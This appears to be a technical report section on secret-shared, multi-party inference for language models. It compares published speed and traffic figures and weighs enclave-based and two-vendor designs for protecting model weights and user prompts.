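Ma and colleagues published the fastest results for language models on GPUs among those that include both model size and time. Each of their two parties had one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The figures below are for one pass through the model, which produces one new token.

| Model | Tokens read in the pass | Time | One-time keys and other prepared material |
|---|---|---|---|
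| BERT-base | 128 | 1.1 s | 14 GB |
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.1 s | 12 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 5.1 s | 66 GB |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 16 | 5.6 s | 69 GB |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 64 | 8.9 s | 134 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16 | 6.2 s | 83 GB |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 64 | 10.6 s | 160 GB |

These times exclude key preparation, which took another 4 to 7 seconds for the Llama models. Each server sent 0.8 GB during the GPT-2 pass and 3.9 GB during the GPT-Neo pass. For comparison, a layer split of a 70-billion-weight model sends about 16 KB per token.

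A KV cache would avoid some of this work by letting the system process only the newest token. But for both Llama models, the time per output token starts at about 4.5 seconds and rises by less than a tenth of a second for each token read. Unless that base time shrinks, each output token would still take several seconds with a cache.

Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public by default and hide only the user's text. Each machine can then multiply by the weights without sending messages, but anyone who broke into either machine would have the model. Hiding the weights too would make the runs slower. Pentyala and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with a small model that predicts whether a drug binds to a protein. Each server sends 0.5 MB per prediction when only the drug is secret and 41.5 MB when the drug, protein and weights are all secret, though part of that increase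 comes from hiding the protein.

Estimating k requires the speed of the same model without protection. Ma and colleagues mainly compare their system with Sigma, an earlier secure system, and find theirs 5% to 22% faster on the Llama models. They also timed BERT and GPT-2 without protection, but in different software, and those runs took 3.3 and 40.6 seconds, longer than the secret-shared runs. Most of the unprotected time was presumably start-up work.

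The B200 tests of confidential mode allow a rough estimate of k. In those tests, an unprotected model with nine billion weights produced a token for each of eight users every 4.5 milliseconds. The Llama passes took 5.6 to 10.6 seconds, about 1,200 to 2,400 times as long. The secure system served one user instead of eight, so its throughput was about 10,000 to 19,000 times lower. Part of this gap does not come from cryptography, because the B200 is a faster GPU and used a KV cache. Even so, k is probably at least in the hundreds, and 1,000 is a round figure. The two pools would then serve 60 ÷ 1,000 requests a second, or one every 17 seconds, while two replicas would serve 160 every second.

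Secret-shared inference has progressed a lot since 2023. *From Models to Services* (2026) credits PUMA, a three-party system, with the first run of a model with seven billion weights, at about five minutes per token. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) reports 200 seconds for PUMA and 832 seconds for BumbleBee, a two-party system. Both PUMA times are more than 20 times as long as those of the 2026 passes, but the systems differ in hardware, number of parties, and perhaps what they keep secret.

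Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, checked how often such comparisons are fair. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among 62 systems that protect prompts, weights or both, they found only one with directly comparable published results, because one team had rebuilt the other's system. They also found that every system's headline speedup involved some change besides better cryptography, such as a different model or a narrower definition of overhead.

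### How far this is from frontier models

The largest model that Das and colleagues found running under standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights. Sigma reached that size in 2024, and no larger one had appeared by July 2026, when they stopped collecting papers. Commercial models can exceed a trillion weights, nearly 100 times as many. For a model with 70 billion weights, Das and colleagues project minutes to hours of computation per token, gigabytes of traffic while it runs, and terabytes for the initial setup.

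Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. This reduces the computation but makes it harder to hide, because the choice of expert reveals information about the token. Running every expert would hide the choice but lose the savings. In *SecMoE*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the machines select the right expert's weights without learning which expert they selected, then compute only with those weights. They report that the model could grow 63-fold while its running time grew 15.2-fold.

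Shen and colleagues' method builds on protocols in which the server holds the weights in readable form. These protocols suit a company that wants to avoid seeing its customers' prompts, but they don't protect a developer's weights from a thief who breaks into the server.

### Giving the faster machine more work

Some protocols give the two parties unequal amounts of work, which could suit unequal accelerators. *Approximating ReLU on a Reduced Ring for Efficient MPC-based Private Inference* (2023) distinguishes client-server protocols, in which the server does most of the computing, from multi-server protocols, in which the load is more balanced. A developer could make the faster vendor's pool the server and the slower vendor's pool the client. But client-server protocols usually rely on homomorphic encryption, and the paper cites a 15-fold speed advantage for multi-server protocols. In the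 example, matching the load to the pools' speeds can recover at most a factor of 2.7.

The client-server arrangement also gives up the protection that secret sharing is meant to provide. In the usual version, the server holds the readable weights and the client the readable prompt. If each pool's trust chain has a 5% chance of breaking, the weights and the prompts each have a 5% chance of leaking, the same as with one vendor and no cryptography. The arrangement makes more sense when the client is the user's own device, because then no one in the data centre has the readable prompt.

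Some balanced protocols still have a smaller imbalance. Many of them use oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of a sender's messages and the sender doesn't learn which. *Interflow* (2026) points out that one step in preparing for these transfers requires more computation from one role than the other. An operator could assign the heavier role to the faster machine, but the matrix multiplications would still be the same size on both sides.

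### Shares inside enclaves from different vendors

Secret sharing assumes that the parties don't combine their shares, and using enclaves from different makers is one way to enforce this. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) proposes running the parties in enclaves from several manufacturers, and possibly in data centres with different operators. Xu and colleagues add that cryptography can't be used to decide which machines should still hold shares after someone finds a flaw, but attestation can show which ones have been patched.

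*CoVault* (2022) is the closest working example, though it analyses personal data and doesn't run language models. Its parties run in enclaves from independent vendors, and its prototype can tolerate the compromise of one of its two enclaves. All the machines are in one data centre to keep the network fast. Xu and colleagues list related systems for key recovery, digital wallets and private analytics, but no published system appears to run a language model's shares on two vendors' confidential accelerators.

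CoVault also detects tampering, which most secure inference systems do not address. Das and colleagues found that 55 of their 62 systems assume that each party follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. That assumption covers an attacker who reads an enclave's memory with a probe, but not one who can run code inside the enclave. The second attacker could change a share to alter the model's answer, or learn about the secret by watching which changes cause errors. CoVault detects such changes by attaching an authentication code to each share.

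This check adds substantial time and data to language model queries. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, estimate that protecting BERT-base against a party that cheats takes 43.9 seconds and 37.6 GB of prepared material per query. The version that assumes both parties follow the protocol takes 18.8 seconds and 17.1 GB.

The dealer is another weak point, since it knows every random number. A thief who has broken both the dealer and one server can subtract the random numbers from the messages and recover the weights. If the dealer and the two servers each have a 5% chance of being broken independently, the chance that at least two break is about 0.73%, compared with 0.25% if only the two servers mattered. If the dealer runs on the same vendor's hardware as one of the servers, a single flaw can break both, and the chance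 returns to about 5%. Using two accelerator vendors is therefore not enough unless the dealer's enclave depends on neither.

Confidential mode would also slow the delivery of the keys. For 64 tokens, the smaller Llama model needs 134 GB of prepared key material. If half goes to each server, loading that half into the GPU takes 1.2 seconds at the B300's normal speed and 6.1 seconds at the speed measured in confidential mode. The slower load would add substantially to an 8.9-second run, and every pass would need a new load because the keys work only once.

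### Cheaper designs and what they give up

Several designs use enclaves to supply the random numbers. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* (2020), each of the two servers has an enclave machine that generates the keys and Beaver triples. This puts a lot of computation and code inside the enclaves, so a later version generates the triples on ordinary machines. Each machine can pick its own shares of a triple's two random numbers, but finding shares of their product requires extra cryptography. The smaller enclave is easier to check, but the ordinary machines do more work.

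Xue and colleagues build on a design that puts a small protected module inside each server's GPU. The two modules agree on a shared key and generate the random numbers themselves, so the servers don't have to receive or store them. In the earlier design, this cut the time for BERT-base from 18.8 seconds to 1.42 seconds and the prepared material sent between machines from 17.1 GB to 0.1 GB. Xue and colleagues add protection against a server that cheats, which raises the time to 3.83 seconds. Their timings come from a performance model calibrated on the earlier design.

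The design gains this speed by giving up the benefit of having two vendors. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the modules see the inputs, and that secret-sharing the comparisons adds no formal secrecy over computing them directly inside the module. A thief who broke either vendor's module could remove the masks from the messages and read everything, so the chance of exposure would be 9.75%, the same as for users' text under replication. The design still protects against an attacker who controls the server's operating system and GPU but hasn't broken the module, though confidential GPUs already aim to do that with a small fraction of the overhead.

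Other designs give one share to the enclave and the rest to ordinary accelerators. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) combines this with a form of encryption in which the enclave can generate its share from a secret key. Such a design can use accelerators that have no enclave, such as Amazon's Trainium. But anyone who breaks the enclave gets the key and can decrypt the other share, so this design also depends on one vendor.

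*SecureInfer* (2025) keeps only the most sensitive parts of a model in an Intel SGX enclave and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU. It takes 2.06 times as long as the GPU alone and produces 8.44 tokens a second, which is slow but usable for a chatbot. The GPU's operator can read whatever the designers judged less sensitive, and an attacker who later finds a way to infer the protected parts from it would not need to break the enclave. Das and colleagues report attacks of this kind on schemes with lower overhead, including one that recovers weights hidden by shuffling.

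A developer could instead secret-share only a few layers between two vendors and run the others normally. If k is 1,000, sharing even one layer of an 80-layer model would make each request take about 13 times as long. The other 79 layers would be readable on one machine or another, and a thief who got them could perhaps train a replacement for the missing one. The activations entering and leaving the shared layer would also be readable, and attackers can turn activations back into text.
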